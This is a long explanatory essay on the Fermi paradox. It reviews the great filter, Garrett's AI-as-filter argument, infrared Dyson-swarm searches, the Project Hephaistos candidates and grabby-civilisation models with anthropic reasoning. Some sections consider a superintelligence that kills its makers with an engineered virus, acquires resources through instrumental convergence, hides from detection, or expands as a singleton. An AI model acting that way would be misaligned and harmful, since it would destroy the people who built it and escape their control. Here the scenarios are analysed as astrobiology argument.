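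A trade of this kind could save planets that neither side had reached yet. Suppose one side values life and the other is indifferent to it. The side that values life could offer the other something in return for leaving enough light for one Earth-like planet around every star. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the indifferent side might accept very little, provided it could steer its collectors out of the way and the other side could check that it had.

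**Leaving it as a reserve.** The zoo hypothesis holds that advanced civilisations know about younger ones and deliberately leave them alone. Kipping cites Forgan's objection that this requires a shared culture across a whole galaxy, which is hard to arrange when messages take tens of thousands of years. This is a good objection to a zoo run by many independent species, but it is much weaker against a singleton, because one decision-maker could set the rules before any probe left home. Armstrong and Sandberg make the same point about early probes that enforce a fixed programme.

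A reserve would protect the biosphere as well as its inhabitants, whereas absorbing the inhabitants would not protect the biosphere. It would also come with conditions, which Sandberg imagines might forbid blowing up stars or sending out self-replicating probes, since either would waste resources the owners were saving. People could test whether such owners exist by building a self-replicating probe and seeing whether anybody stopped them. Sandberg doesn't recommend this, because the owners might send a large asteroid instead of a warning.

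## Whether AI can explain why no other civilisation has been seen

Astronomers have found no sign of any civilisation beyond Earth. One proposed explanation is that civilisations tend to build a superintelligence, which destroys them before they can settle other planets. If that's right, humanity may face the same danger. But a superintelligence that killed its makers could still build structures around stars, so the explanation would also need to account for why nobody has seen one.

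### Where a filter could be

The great filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a visible, expanding civilisation. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) cites Bostrom's description of it as a "probability barrier". If the Milky Way has ten billion planets where life could start, and no civilisation has ever spread across it, then the chance of any one planet producing such a civilisation is probably not much more than one in ten billion.

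We can't tell from the silence alone which step is so hard. It could be the origin of life or the evolution of intelligence, in which case we have already passed it. It could also lie between our present technology and the settlement of space, and then almost every civilisation that reaches our stage fails. Signs of life on Mars, even extinct life, could therefore be bad news. If life had started there independently, the early steps would look easier, and more of the filter would have to be ahead of us.

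*Fermi and Lotka* suggests that the filter may just be the accumulated risk of living in a dangerous universe, rather than a single step. For example, a species with a 99.9% chance of surviving each thousand years has only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten million years.

### Garrett's argument

The astronomer Michael Garrett proposes AI as a late filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), and describes two ways it could destroy a civilisation. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons, and its rapid decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the people and their machines. Or a superintelligence might find living things a nuisance because they use so much energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

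A species living on several planets might survive, since the others could learn from a disaster on the first. Garrett doubts that many species get that far in time. Superintelligence may be only decades away for us, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. He therefore assumes that a civilisation typically remains detectable for only 100 to 200 years, and puts this into the Drake equation:

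N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way at any one time. R is the rate at which stars form, fp is the share of stars with planets, and ne is the average number of habitable planets per star with planets. fl is the share of habitable planets where life begins, fi is the share of planets with life where intelligence evolves, and fc is the share of intelligent species that develop detectable technology. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

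Garrett takes the product of the first three factors to be about 0.1, which astronomers know fairly well. He uses 0.1 for the product of the next three as well, and calls this highly optimistic. That gives:

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

If the time a civilisation spends sending detectable signals (L in the Drake equation) is 100 to 200 years, the number of such civilisations in the galaxy at any time (N) is one or two. With so few to find, and radio telescopes that can see only a tiny part of the sky at once, it isn't surprising that nobody has detected one.

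This shows that short lifetimes are consistent with our having seen no other civilisation, but so are many other assumptions. Garrett notes that biologists favour values many orders of magnitude smaller than his for the three biological factors. If the product of these factors were a million times smaller, civilisations could last ten million years each and N would still be only 0.1.

### The machine would still be there

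In Garrett's second scenario, the superintelligence survives. He doubts that it would need its makers, and he thinks a civilisation of machines would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread throughout the galaxy. Machines would not need air or food, and they might be able to make journeys lasting thousands of years.

A superintelligence that spread through space would be at least as easy to see as its makers would have been, since a Dyson swarm gives off the same heat whoever built it. If a superintelligence killed its makers and then expanded, that would explain why we haven't met the makers, but not why we see no sign of the superintelligence. Its absence may even be harder to explain than theirs. The makers might have stayed at home because they were poor travellers or lost interest, whereas instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to keep acquiring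 resources.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* makes a similar reply to Garrett. It accepts that AI may be dangerous, but argues that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and autonomous industry wouldn't send out at least some quiet probes or archives.

Garrett's conclusion refers to the end of both the biological civilisation and the machine one that follows. The nuclear war he describes would end both if it came early enough, but he doesn't explain why a superintelligence that had already killed its makers would die as well. He takes the fact that nobody has seen a civilisation spanning many stars as further support for a filter, but that is the observation he needs to explain.

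Any explanation of this kind also has to apply to almost every civilisation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out that even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain why we see no others. If N is 0.01 × L, as in Garrett's own figures, a new civilisation appears in the Milky Way about once a century, which at a steady rate makes 50 million over the past five billion years. If just one in a million left behind an expanding machine, there would have been about 50 such machines, nearly all with enough time to fill the galaxy. The proportion would have to be about one in 70 million for there to be an even chance that none ever set out.

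This calculation treats the civilisations as independent, but they might not be. If building a superintelligence nearly always produces the same kind of goal, nearly all the machines might stay at home for the same reason. Anyone who relies on this argument has to say what that reason is.

### If the machine dies too

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that falling birth rates are the filter and that machines gradually take over the work. Dougan suggests that we don't see those machines colonising the galaxy because they never become conscious. On this account, they remain tools and stop operating when the last of their makers dies.

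A machine that needs somebody to repair it or give it new instructions would stop once nobody was there to do so, but a machine doesn't have to be conscious to keep going. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes only have to mine, build and launch, and a machine guarding a vase could keep guarding it as long as it had spare parts. One automated factory instructed to keep expanding could be enough to break Dougan's rule.

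A fairly weak AI is less likely to outlast its makers. One that could start a nuclear war but couldn't run a power station by itself would leave nothing behind. A civilisation could plausibly end this way, but for this to explain why we have seen no others, every civilisation would have to fight a fatal war before automating its industry. Fifty million civilisations would probably include some that had a single government or never built nuclear weapons.

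### If it stays small

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) offers "mundanity" as an explanation for why no other civilisation has been seen. It notes that enclosing a star would take significant engineering, and that there is no clear way to use a whole galaxy's energy without building Dyson spheres around most of its stars.

If physics or engineering prevents machines from copying themselves from raw rock or surviving the journey to another star, the same obstacle applies to every civilisation. But it would also keep the makers at home, so the explanation wouldn't require AI to have killed them. It would also protect planets around other stars from a singleton built here.

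Limits on what machines want are less reliable. Diminishing returns might persuade many of them to stop expanding, but a single machine that valued every extra star equally could fill the galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* discusses a 2026 article by Popov, who argues that people want to explore space partly for prestige and that a rational AI wouldn't. The paper agrees about people but rejects the conclusion that no AI would expand, because what is rational depends on the goal. A machine that wants to preserve knowledge or observe rare biospheres has a good reason to send probes.

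### If it hides

According to the second paper of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, a swarm would most naturally give off its waste energy as mid-infrared radiation, which existing telescopes can detect.

The machine could make this radiation harder to notice by giving it off at a lower temperature. Osmanov (2025), in *Megastructures of type-III civilizations orbiting galaxies*, considers structures so far from a galaxy's centre that the galaxy's radiation there is indistinguishable from the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang. A colder swarm would have to be much larger, however. A surface's radiated power is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so a swarm at 3 kelvin needs at least (300/3)⁴, or 100 million, times the area of one at 300 kelvin to radiate the same power. A machine might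 accept this if it badly wanted to hide, or if running its equipment so cold let it get more work out of the starlight.

Machines could hide much more easily by using very little energy. Present telescopes could not detect ten-kilogram probes scattered around the galaxy, or a machine that enclosed one star in a billion. This is probably the best explanation of the silence that involves surviving machines, because it needs no special physics, though it does require all of them to use little energy. It would also be fairly good news for life elsewhere, since such machines would leave nearly every planet with its light.

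### If it waits

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković develop Sandberg's idea that advanced civilisations are waiting for a colder universe, where computing would take less energy. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers. The idea came from thinking about the best possible outcome for a civilisation in the very distant future, and they later applied it to the Fermi question.

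In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argue that the hypothesis is wrong about which resource is scarce. To erase a bit of information, a computer must move disorder elsewhere. A cold sky can absorb this disorder, but so can any large system that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, one bit for each bit erased. The universe is already full of such systems, so a civilisation can use them now and gains nothing by waiting.

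If they are right, the main reason to wait disappears. Even if they are wrong, the hypothesis has a problem, because it requires every machine to be patient. A machine that valued benefits 5% less for each year of delay wouldn't wait two thousand years, let alone a trillion, for a 10³⁰-fold gain in computing.

### What searches of other galaxies have excluded

If a machine enclosed most of the stars in a galaxy, the galaxy would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. For the third paper of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, published in 2015, Griffith and colleagues looked for this pattern in about 100,000 galaxies, using data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. According to Sandberg and colleagues, no galaxy in the survey had a civilisation using more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight,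 and only a few were consistent with one using more than 50%.

This limits how common such civilisations can be. If a share f of galaxies had one, the chance of finding none among n galaxies would be (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang et al., 2026) uses the same rule. With 100,000 galaxies, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 33,000 has a civilisation using over 85% of the galaxy's starlight.

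The survey couldn't detect smaller swarms because dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as infrared. Curtis and colleagues, in the fifth paper of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026), dealt with this by modelling the stars, dust and central black hole of each galaxy separately. They added artificial swarms to the data for 129 real galaxies to find the smallest swarm they could detect. In old galaxies that form few new stars, they could detect a swarm that used 4–5% of the starlight. In spirals like the Milky Way, which have much more dust, a swarm had to use about 20%.

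None of the 129 galaxies showed convincing evidence of a swarm. Those with a bright, dusty centre were the hardest to interpret. A swarm using 18% of the starlight could fit the data for one of them, M77, but the figure fell to 10% when Curtis and colleagues left out the centre, where a black hole heats the dust. A swarm covering the whole galaxy should have been spread out like the stars.

| Search | Galaxies covered | What it could detect | What it could have missed |
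|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 | Swarms using more than 50–85% of the starlight | Smaller swarms, and very cold ones |
| Lacki, with the Planck satellite (2016) | About 3 million | Galaxies completely enclosed at just above the temperature of the microwave background | Partial swarms, and warmer ones |
| Huang and colleagues | About 20,000 | Swarms using more than about 2–3% of a typical galaxy's starlight, at 150–600 kelvin | Swarms in galaxies with very dusty or active centres, which they left out |
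| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | Swarms using 4–5% of the starlight in old galaxies and 20% in spirals | Swarms colder than about 100 kelvin, and rare ones |

Huang's limits look much tighter than Griffith's, but Curtis and colleagues point out that they aren't measurements of individual galaxies. Huang's team compared the infrared light with the output of a typical galaxy like ours, so their figures don't show what share of its own starlight each galaxy could be losing. Curtis's limits do show this, but the sample is so small that up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have swarms using a quarter of their starlight.

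*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes from radio surveys that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies produces artificial radio emission with the power of a whole galaxy. This limit weakens or disappears below about a hundred-thousandth of that power. A machine with no one to communicate with might also not broadcast at all.

Curtis and colleagues estimate that settlers could cross a galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, which is short compared with its age, so nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or fully settled. Even Griffith's loose limit is therefore useful evidence against machines that enclose every star. But none of these searches could detect a machine that used 1% of the stars in each galaxy, or one that started too recently for us to see. We see a galaxy 300 million light years away as it was 300 million years ago.

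### Seven candidates in the Milky Way

Astronomers can look for smaller structures nearby. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven with unexplained infrared light. All seven were red dwarfs, small, cool stars of the most common kind. Their light matched models in which a swarm of collectors at between 100 and 275 kelvin captured 7–17% of the star's output.

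Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) soon offered an ordinary explanation in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*. They found radio sources close to three of the stars, labelled A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely give off detectable radio waves, but distant galaxies with active black holes often do, so they proposed that dusty galaxies happened to lie almost directly behind the stars. WISE cannot separate objects closer together than about 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so it would have recorded each star and the galaxy behind it as one object.

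Follow-up work has since supported this for most of the seven:

- Sharper radio observations showed that the source near G is an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star.
- Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared the stars' exact positions with the centres of the infrared light. They found strong evidence of a background source for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, marginal evidence for E and F, and none for D.
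- Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. Each has a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away that accounts for the extra infrared light. A Dyson sphere would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across.

That leaves A and F without a settled explanation. D is a reason not to read much into this, because it showed no sign of a background galaxy until astronomers observed it with a better telescope. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper that the stars themselves seem to be normal red dwarfs, with no sign of the youth that would usually explain so much dust.

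Suazo's team had considered background galaxies and expected few of them. They calculated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy almost directly behind them, which gives about two among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths. But as Zackrisson and colleagues explain, some of those stars may have been detected at those wavelengths only because a background galaxy added enough infrared light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60. That is probably too many, since other checks would have rejected most of those galaxies, but it shows how a search for rare objects can mostly find chance alignments.

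More candidates will probably turn up. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) reports another small star with more infrared light than expected, and discusses warm dust and a hidden background source as possible explanations.

Even if all of these turn out to be natural, Project Hephaistos has covered only about one in 50,000 of the Milky Way's stars, so it would almost certainly have missed a machine that had enclosed a single star somewhere in the galaxy. It would also have missed any star that a finished swarm had hidden completely, because the search started from stars visible in ordinary light.

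### An answer without a late filter

There may be no other civilisations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that people wrongly thought this unlikely because they put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation.

They illustrate the mistake with a toy model. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability of it having none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

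If we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat the calculation many times, the average is still 100 civilisations, but much of it comes from a few runs in which most of the factors are high. The median run has only about nine civilisations, and 21% of runs have none, because a few low factors are enough to leave the galaxy empty. An empty galaxy is therefore not very surprising.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues give each factor a range that reflects what scientists know about it. L, for example, runs from 100 years to ten billion, with each tenfold step equally likely. The widest range by far is for fl, the share of habitable planets on which life begins. They calculate it as:

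fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

The expected number of times life starts on a planet is λVt, where λ is how often life starts in a given volume of suitable chemicals in a given time, V is the volume of those chemicals on the planet, and t is the time available. Nobody knows how life began, so λ could be almost anything. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" represents λVt by a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

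The resulting average for N is 27 million civilisations in the Milky Way, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that N is below 1, in which case we are probably alone in the galaxy, and a 38% chance that it is so low that we are probably alone in the observable universe. Combining other scientists' published estimates for each factor instead gives chances of 30% and 10%.

The 38% depends heavily on the width of the curve for the origin of life. That curve gives about a 42% chance that life begins on fewer than one in ten billion habitable planets. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, that chance would be about 2%. But nobody can yet justify such a narrow range, and the lower figures from published estimates are still high enough to make an empty galaxy unsurprising.

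These chances don't yet take into account that nobody has seen anyone. Sandberg and colleagues update them on several versions of that evidence.

| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-spanning civilisation in the Ĝ survey | 66% | 54% |
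| Nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Listening to nearby stars hardly changes the answer, but the absence of large-scale settlement changes it a lot, though only if civilisations are able and willing to spread. For the Ĝ survey, Sandberg and colleagues assume a 50% chance that spanning a galaxy is possible and a 1% chance that a given civilisation manages it. The last row is also hard to interpret because observers like us couldn't have appeared in a region that another civilisation already occupied.

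Depending on the evidence, the update lowers the median estimate of fl by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the median for L by a factor of about two at most. The estimate of fl changes most because it is the most uncertain, which leaves more room for the true value to be very low. The silence is therefore mainly a reason to think that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that civilisations die young, whether from AI or any other cause.

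Sandberg and colleagues find that their conclusion holds unless the uncertainty about the early steps shrinks to less than seven orders of magnitude. Discovering that life began independently on Mars would remove much of that uncertainty. Garrett's nuclear war would then deserve more attention as an explanation for why no other civilisation has been seen, although the superintelligence that survives the war in his scenario would still have to be somewhere nobody has looked.

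## What models of expanding civilisations infer from our own existence

People could only have appeared in a part of space that no other civilisation had taken over. If one had filled the Milky Way a billion years ago and kept new ones from arising there, we wouldn't exist. Several researchers have built models that allow for this, and use them to estimate how much of the universe is already occupied, how soon the rest will be, and how likely a civilisation at our stage is to survive.

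### Why a young civilisation always finds empty space

Suppose expanding civilisations hold 90% of space, and no new civilisation can start inside their territory. Every new one then starts in the other 10%, where its astronomers find that nobody has settled their surroundings, just as they would if the whole universe were empty. Because of this selection effect, we can't infer how much of the universe is unoccupied from the emptiness of our own galaxy alone.

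We might see an expanding civilisation before it reaches us, but the faster it expands, the less time we have to notice it. Ignoring the expansion of space, suppose one starts a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light. Its light reaches us after a billion years and its probes after two billion, so we have a billion years to notice it. At 99% of light speed, the probes arrive only about 10 million years after the light.

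Fast expanders are also less likely to be in view at any given moment. If a group of civilisations all started expanding at the same time in the past, at a fraction v of light speed, then light has by now reached us from those within some distance d. Of these, the ones within distance vd, or v³ of the total, have already arrived, so we could see the remaining 1 − v³ coming.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Warning time from a billion light years away | Share in view but not yet here |
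|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 billion years | 87.5% |
| 75% | 333 million years | 58% |
| 90% | 111 million years | 27% |
| 99% | 10 million years | 3% |

An expander that took a long time to change the galaxies it reached would be even harder to spot. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) describes a scenario in which probes travel at 94% of light speed and visible engineering starts 800 million years after they pass. Space stretches during the delay, so the boundary between altered and unaltered galaxies can move outwards faster than light, even though no probe does. In this scenario, expanders already hold nearly 99% of the universe, but an altered galaxy is visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space.

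### How much of space is still empty

Olson took the mathematics from physicists who study phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new phase appear at random and grow until they fill everything. In the simplest version of the model, expanders start at random places and spread in all directions at one speed until they meet. The fraction of space that is still empty is:

g = e^(−αv³s)

Here α is the appearance rate, the number of expanders that start every billion years in a cube of space a billion light years on each side, and v is the speed, as before. The last term, s, combines how the appearance rate has varied over cosmic history with how much time each expander has had to grow. In Olson (2020), *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, s is about 1,268 in these units.

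The product αv³s is the average number of expanders that would have reached any given place by now. They start independently, so the chance that none has arrived is e raised to minus that average. With α at 0.001 (one expander per cube every trillion years), 85% of space is still empty if expanders travel at half the speed of light, and 40% if they travel at nine-tenths of it. With α ten times as high, the figures fall to 20% and 0.01%.

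Astronomy gives some guidance about s. Olson based the 2015 version on the rate at which Earth-like planets form, and assumed that intelligence takes at least 4.5 billion years to evolve on a planet that stays suitable for six billion years. There is no comparable evidence for α. He tried values across five orders of magnitude, mostly because they gave convenient timescales. In his baseline scenario, expanders move at half the speed of light and already hold about 88% of the universe. He doesn't claim that this scenario is the most probable.

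In that baseline, an expander that started today would end up with about 0.31 cubes on average, or roughly 300 times the volume of the Virgo Supercluster. Without rivals, it could take about 2,500 cubes at the same speed. An expander that started very early would get hundreds of times as much as one starting today.

### Fitting the model to our own history

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, tried to estimate all the unknowns from data. Their "grabby" civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they hold, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. In place of a planet-formation curve, they use a simple power law for the chance that one has started in a small, unoccupied region by time t:

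chance = (t/k)ⁿ

The model has three unknowns: the constant k, which sets how common grabby civilisations are; the power n, which sets how steeply their number rises over time; and the speed at which they expand.

The power n comes from the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Carter supposed that intelligent life requires several unlikely steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet lasts. The chance of completing n such steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce intelligent life.

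On the rare planets that complete all n steps, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, however hard each one was. They divide the planet's habitable period into n + 1 roughly equal gaps, including the time left at the end. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain for complex life. Taking that remainder as one gap gives 5.4/1.1 − 1, or about 3.9 steps. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, and using that gap instead gives 12.5 steps. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

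*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness* uses today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate the constant k, which helps set how often grabby civilisations appear. It assumes that humans have some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, so today's date is roughly a random draw from the dates when grabby civilisations start. This holds even if we never expand. The paper compares it to landing on a strange planet and judging its gravity from how high you could jump, without actually jumping.

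Large regions occupied by expanding civilisations would usually look much bigger than the full Moon, and we see none. We would probably see some if these civilisations expanded slowly, so speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit poorly with what we observe. This estimate assumes that occupied galaxies look different enough for us to have noticed.

From these inputs, they estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet such a civilisation 200 million to 2 billion years from now. They also give detailed results for two combinations of speed and power. The ranges below cover the middle half of the results.

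| | Half of light speed, n = 6 | Three-quarters of light speed, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| When grabby civilisations start (billion years after the Big Bang) | 15.3–21.2 | 13.5–16.0 |
| Time until our descendants would meet one | 490 million–2.2 billion years | 190–880 million years |
| Share of space still empty | 32–83% | 29–81% |

If the estimates are right, a singleton built on Earth would get much less of the universe than its probes could reach in principle. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, even 30 million galaxies fill less than a thousandth of the volume that light leaving Earth could reach. That limits how much harm a bad singleton could do to life elsewhere, although rival expanding civilisations might treat the remaining planets no better.

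In the model, we should expect our galaxy to have ever contained another quiet civilisation, meaning one that doesn't expand, only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. We should expect one to exist now only if the ratio is more than ten million to one, assuming each lasts a million years. A quiet civilisation's chance of becoming grabby is one divided by that ratio. So people who think humans have a decent chance of settling the galaxies should expect the Milky Way to contain no other civilisations.

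### Does being early mean that time is running out?

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If a civilisation requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. We should then expect nearly all civilisations to appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would appear after today, unless the number of hard steps is below three and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

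In models of expanding civilisations, a deadline would explain why we are here so early. If expanding ("grabby") civilisations will occupy all of space over the next few billion years, no civilisation can start in empty space after that, and our date is unremarkable among the dates when one still could. The deadline is too distant to affect plans for this century.

Whether our early appearance is puzzling depends on whether planets around dim, long-lived stars can support advanced life. These planets may always keep the same side facing their star, and flares or an early loss of atmosphere could make them barren. If no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, we would be somewhere in the earliest 10.6% of civilisations, according to the calculations for n = 6. At the top of that range, our early appearance would be a one-in-ten coincidence and would hardly need a cosmic explanation.

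Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection works only if we can rule out nearly all dim stars, not if they are just somewhat less suitable. They think ruling them out would be justified only if advanced life had to follow a path much like the Earth's. For example, most of the problems with dim stars would matter little on a planet covered by ocean, and such planets seem to be common. This is a fair reply to anyone who is sure that dim stars are lifeless. But nobody has found life on an ocean planet, and if there is none around dim stars, we may not be early enough to need a deadline to explain our timing.

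The hard steps are also open to doubt. Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. Mills and colleagues have since challenged the model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). They question the assumption that life evolves independently of changes in its star, and point out that the environment could have delayed our arrival. For instance, if large animals had to wait for oxygen to build up, their late appearance wouldn't show that they were unlikely. Mills and colleagues think humans or something like them were more likely to evolve than Carter's model implies, though they don't claim that our species was inevitable.

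In the grabby model, a fixed delay shortens the time available without raising n, the number of hard steps. With one hard step instead of six, a planet that lasts ten times as long has only ten times the chance of producing a civilisation, so fewer civilisations arise later and our early arrival is less surprising. But if dim stars are as suitable as others and their planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are still among the earliest 1%, whatever n is. And if civilisations arise more easily than Carter thought, it is harder to explain why we see no expanding ones.

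### Closed to newcomers, with or without life

Hanson and colleagues' model of grabby civilisations doesn't support the conclusion some people draw from our early date, that the universe won't stay compatible with biological life for long. The model allows that grabby civilisations might let others arise inside their territory. Hanson and colleagues leave these out of the count because anyone born there could see that another civilisation already controlled the territory, and we apparently see no such thing. This exclusion is a matter of definition, and they have no evidence about what happens to the inhabitants.

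In this model, as in Kipping's, a galaxy can therefore be closed and still be full of life. A singleton that left every living planet its sunlight would explain our early date as well as one that boiled every ocean, so we can't infer from the date which kind is more common.

We also can't infer from the model whether expanders are biological or artificial. To show that they kill any life they find, we would need the separate arguments about what they want and how they use energy.

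### Two ways to reason from your own existence

Our early arrival is surprising only if we had reason to expect a typical date, and philosophers disagree about whether we did.

Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they put one person in a room numbered 1. On tails, they put ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and see that your door is numbered 1. What are the chances that the coin landed heads?

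| | Self-sampling assumption | Self-indication assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see the number | 50% | 9% |
| After you see that it is 1 | 91% | 50% |

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the people who actually exist. Waking up gives you no evidence about the coin, since somebody wakes up either way. But a random person has a one-in-ten chance of being in room 1 after tails and is certain to be there after heads, so learning that you are in room 1 makes heads ten times as likely as tails. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* describes SSA as favouring worlds in which the people you might be make up a larger share of the population.

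Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Tails produces ten times as many people as heads, so when you wake you think tails is ten times as likely. If you then see that you are in room 1, the two become equally likely again, because room 1 holds one person either way.

If the room numbers stand for the dates when civilisations arise, ours is low. Someone using SSA will take this as evidence that few civilisations arise later, which is how the argument from earliness works. Someone using SIA won't, because a civilisation at our date is equally likely whether or not others follow. So they can't infer a deadline from our early date, even if dim stars turn out to be perfect for life.

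Both rules have awkward consequences. SSA requires a reference class, the group from which you imagine yourself drawn, and the answer can depend on which group you choose. Hanson and colleagues compare us with other civilisations that start in empty space. If we instead compared ourselves with every individual who will ever live, including the inhabitants of civilisations that span millions of galaxies, the fact that we live outside such a civilisation would be evidence against their existence.

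The self-indication assumption (SIA) can make people too confident. In a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher, a philosopher uses it to favour theories with huge numbers of observers, and continues to favour them as experimental evidence against them accumulates. Olson avoids the crudest version of this problem by counting only observers in our particular situation, in an empty galaxy at this date. Too many expanding civilisations would leave few such galaxies, which limits the estimate of how common those civilisations are.

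### The chance of seeing somebody else

In the 2020 paper, Olson applies SIA to the appearance rate α. He starts out almost completely ignorant of it, giving every order of magnitude the same weight, and then updates on our existence. Universes with a higher α also have more civilisations at our stage, so SIA favours them. But a high α also means that expanders have already filled most of space, which leaves less room for us. Combining the two narrows α to about three orders of magnitude, and the chance that at least one expander is visible from here comes out as:

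1 − v³

The probability of seeing at least one expander equals the share of expanders that are in view but not yet here. The expected number in view is 1/v³ − 1. At half the speed of light, the chance of seeing at least one is 87.5%, and the average number in view is seven. The chance falls to 50% at about 80% of light speed and to 27% at 90%.

If expanding civilisations travelled at half the speed of light, a survey covering 35% of the sky would have a 71% chance of including one. Searches so far have found no convincing case, but they don't test this prediction very well. Olson concluded in 2015 that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably very far away, so surveys of galaxies near our supercluster would be unlikely to find it.

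SIA can also be used to forecast how much of the universe will stay empty forever, and this forecast doesn't depend on our being early. Even if a perfect search of the whole sky found nobody, by Olson's formula expanders moving at half the speed of light would be expected to leave only about 5% of the universe untouched, because most of their expansion lies in the future. On the same assumption, expanders moving at a tenth of light speed would leave about 86%. So whether room remains for new civilisations depends mainly on how fast anyone can travel between galaxies.

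The simplicity of these results is a reason to distrust them. They barely change with the history of planet formation or with how uncertain we were to begin with, so nearly all the information must come from the self-indication assumption (SIA). Olson calls SIA the weakest link in the argument and wouldn't be very surprised if another rule turned out to suit cosmology better.

### What an empty sky implies for our survival

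Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, apply the same model to our own future. They split α into γ, the rate at which civilisations like ours appear, and q, the share of them that go on to expand. Under SIA, they divide the original probability of each possible value of q by q, and that of each possible speed v by v³, then rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

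These changes favour low values because rare or slow expanders leave more space empty, which allows more civilisations like ours to exist at this date. If you think q, the chance that a civilisation like ours expands, is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, dividing by q makes 10% five times as likely as 50%. Your estimate of q then falls from 30% to about 17%.

The effect on speed is much stronger. Someone undecided between top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed should become 99.9% sure of the slower one. Olson and Ord treat this as a prediction that engineers could test fairly soon. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to build interstellar craft, aims for 20% of light speed, and on this reasoning it should meet unexpected difficulties. If much higher speeds start to look practical, either SIA or the model of expansion is wrong in some way.

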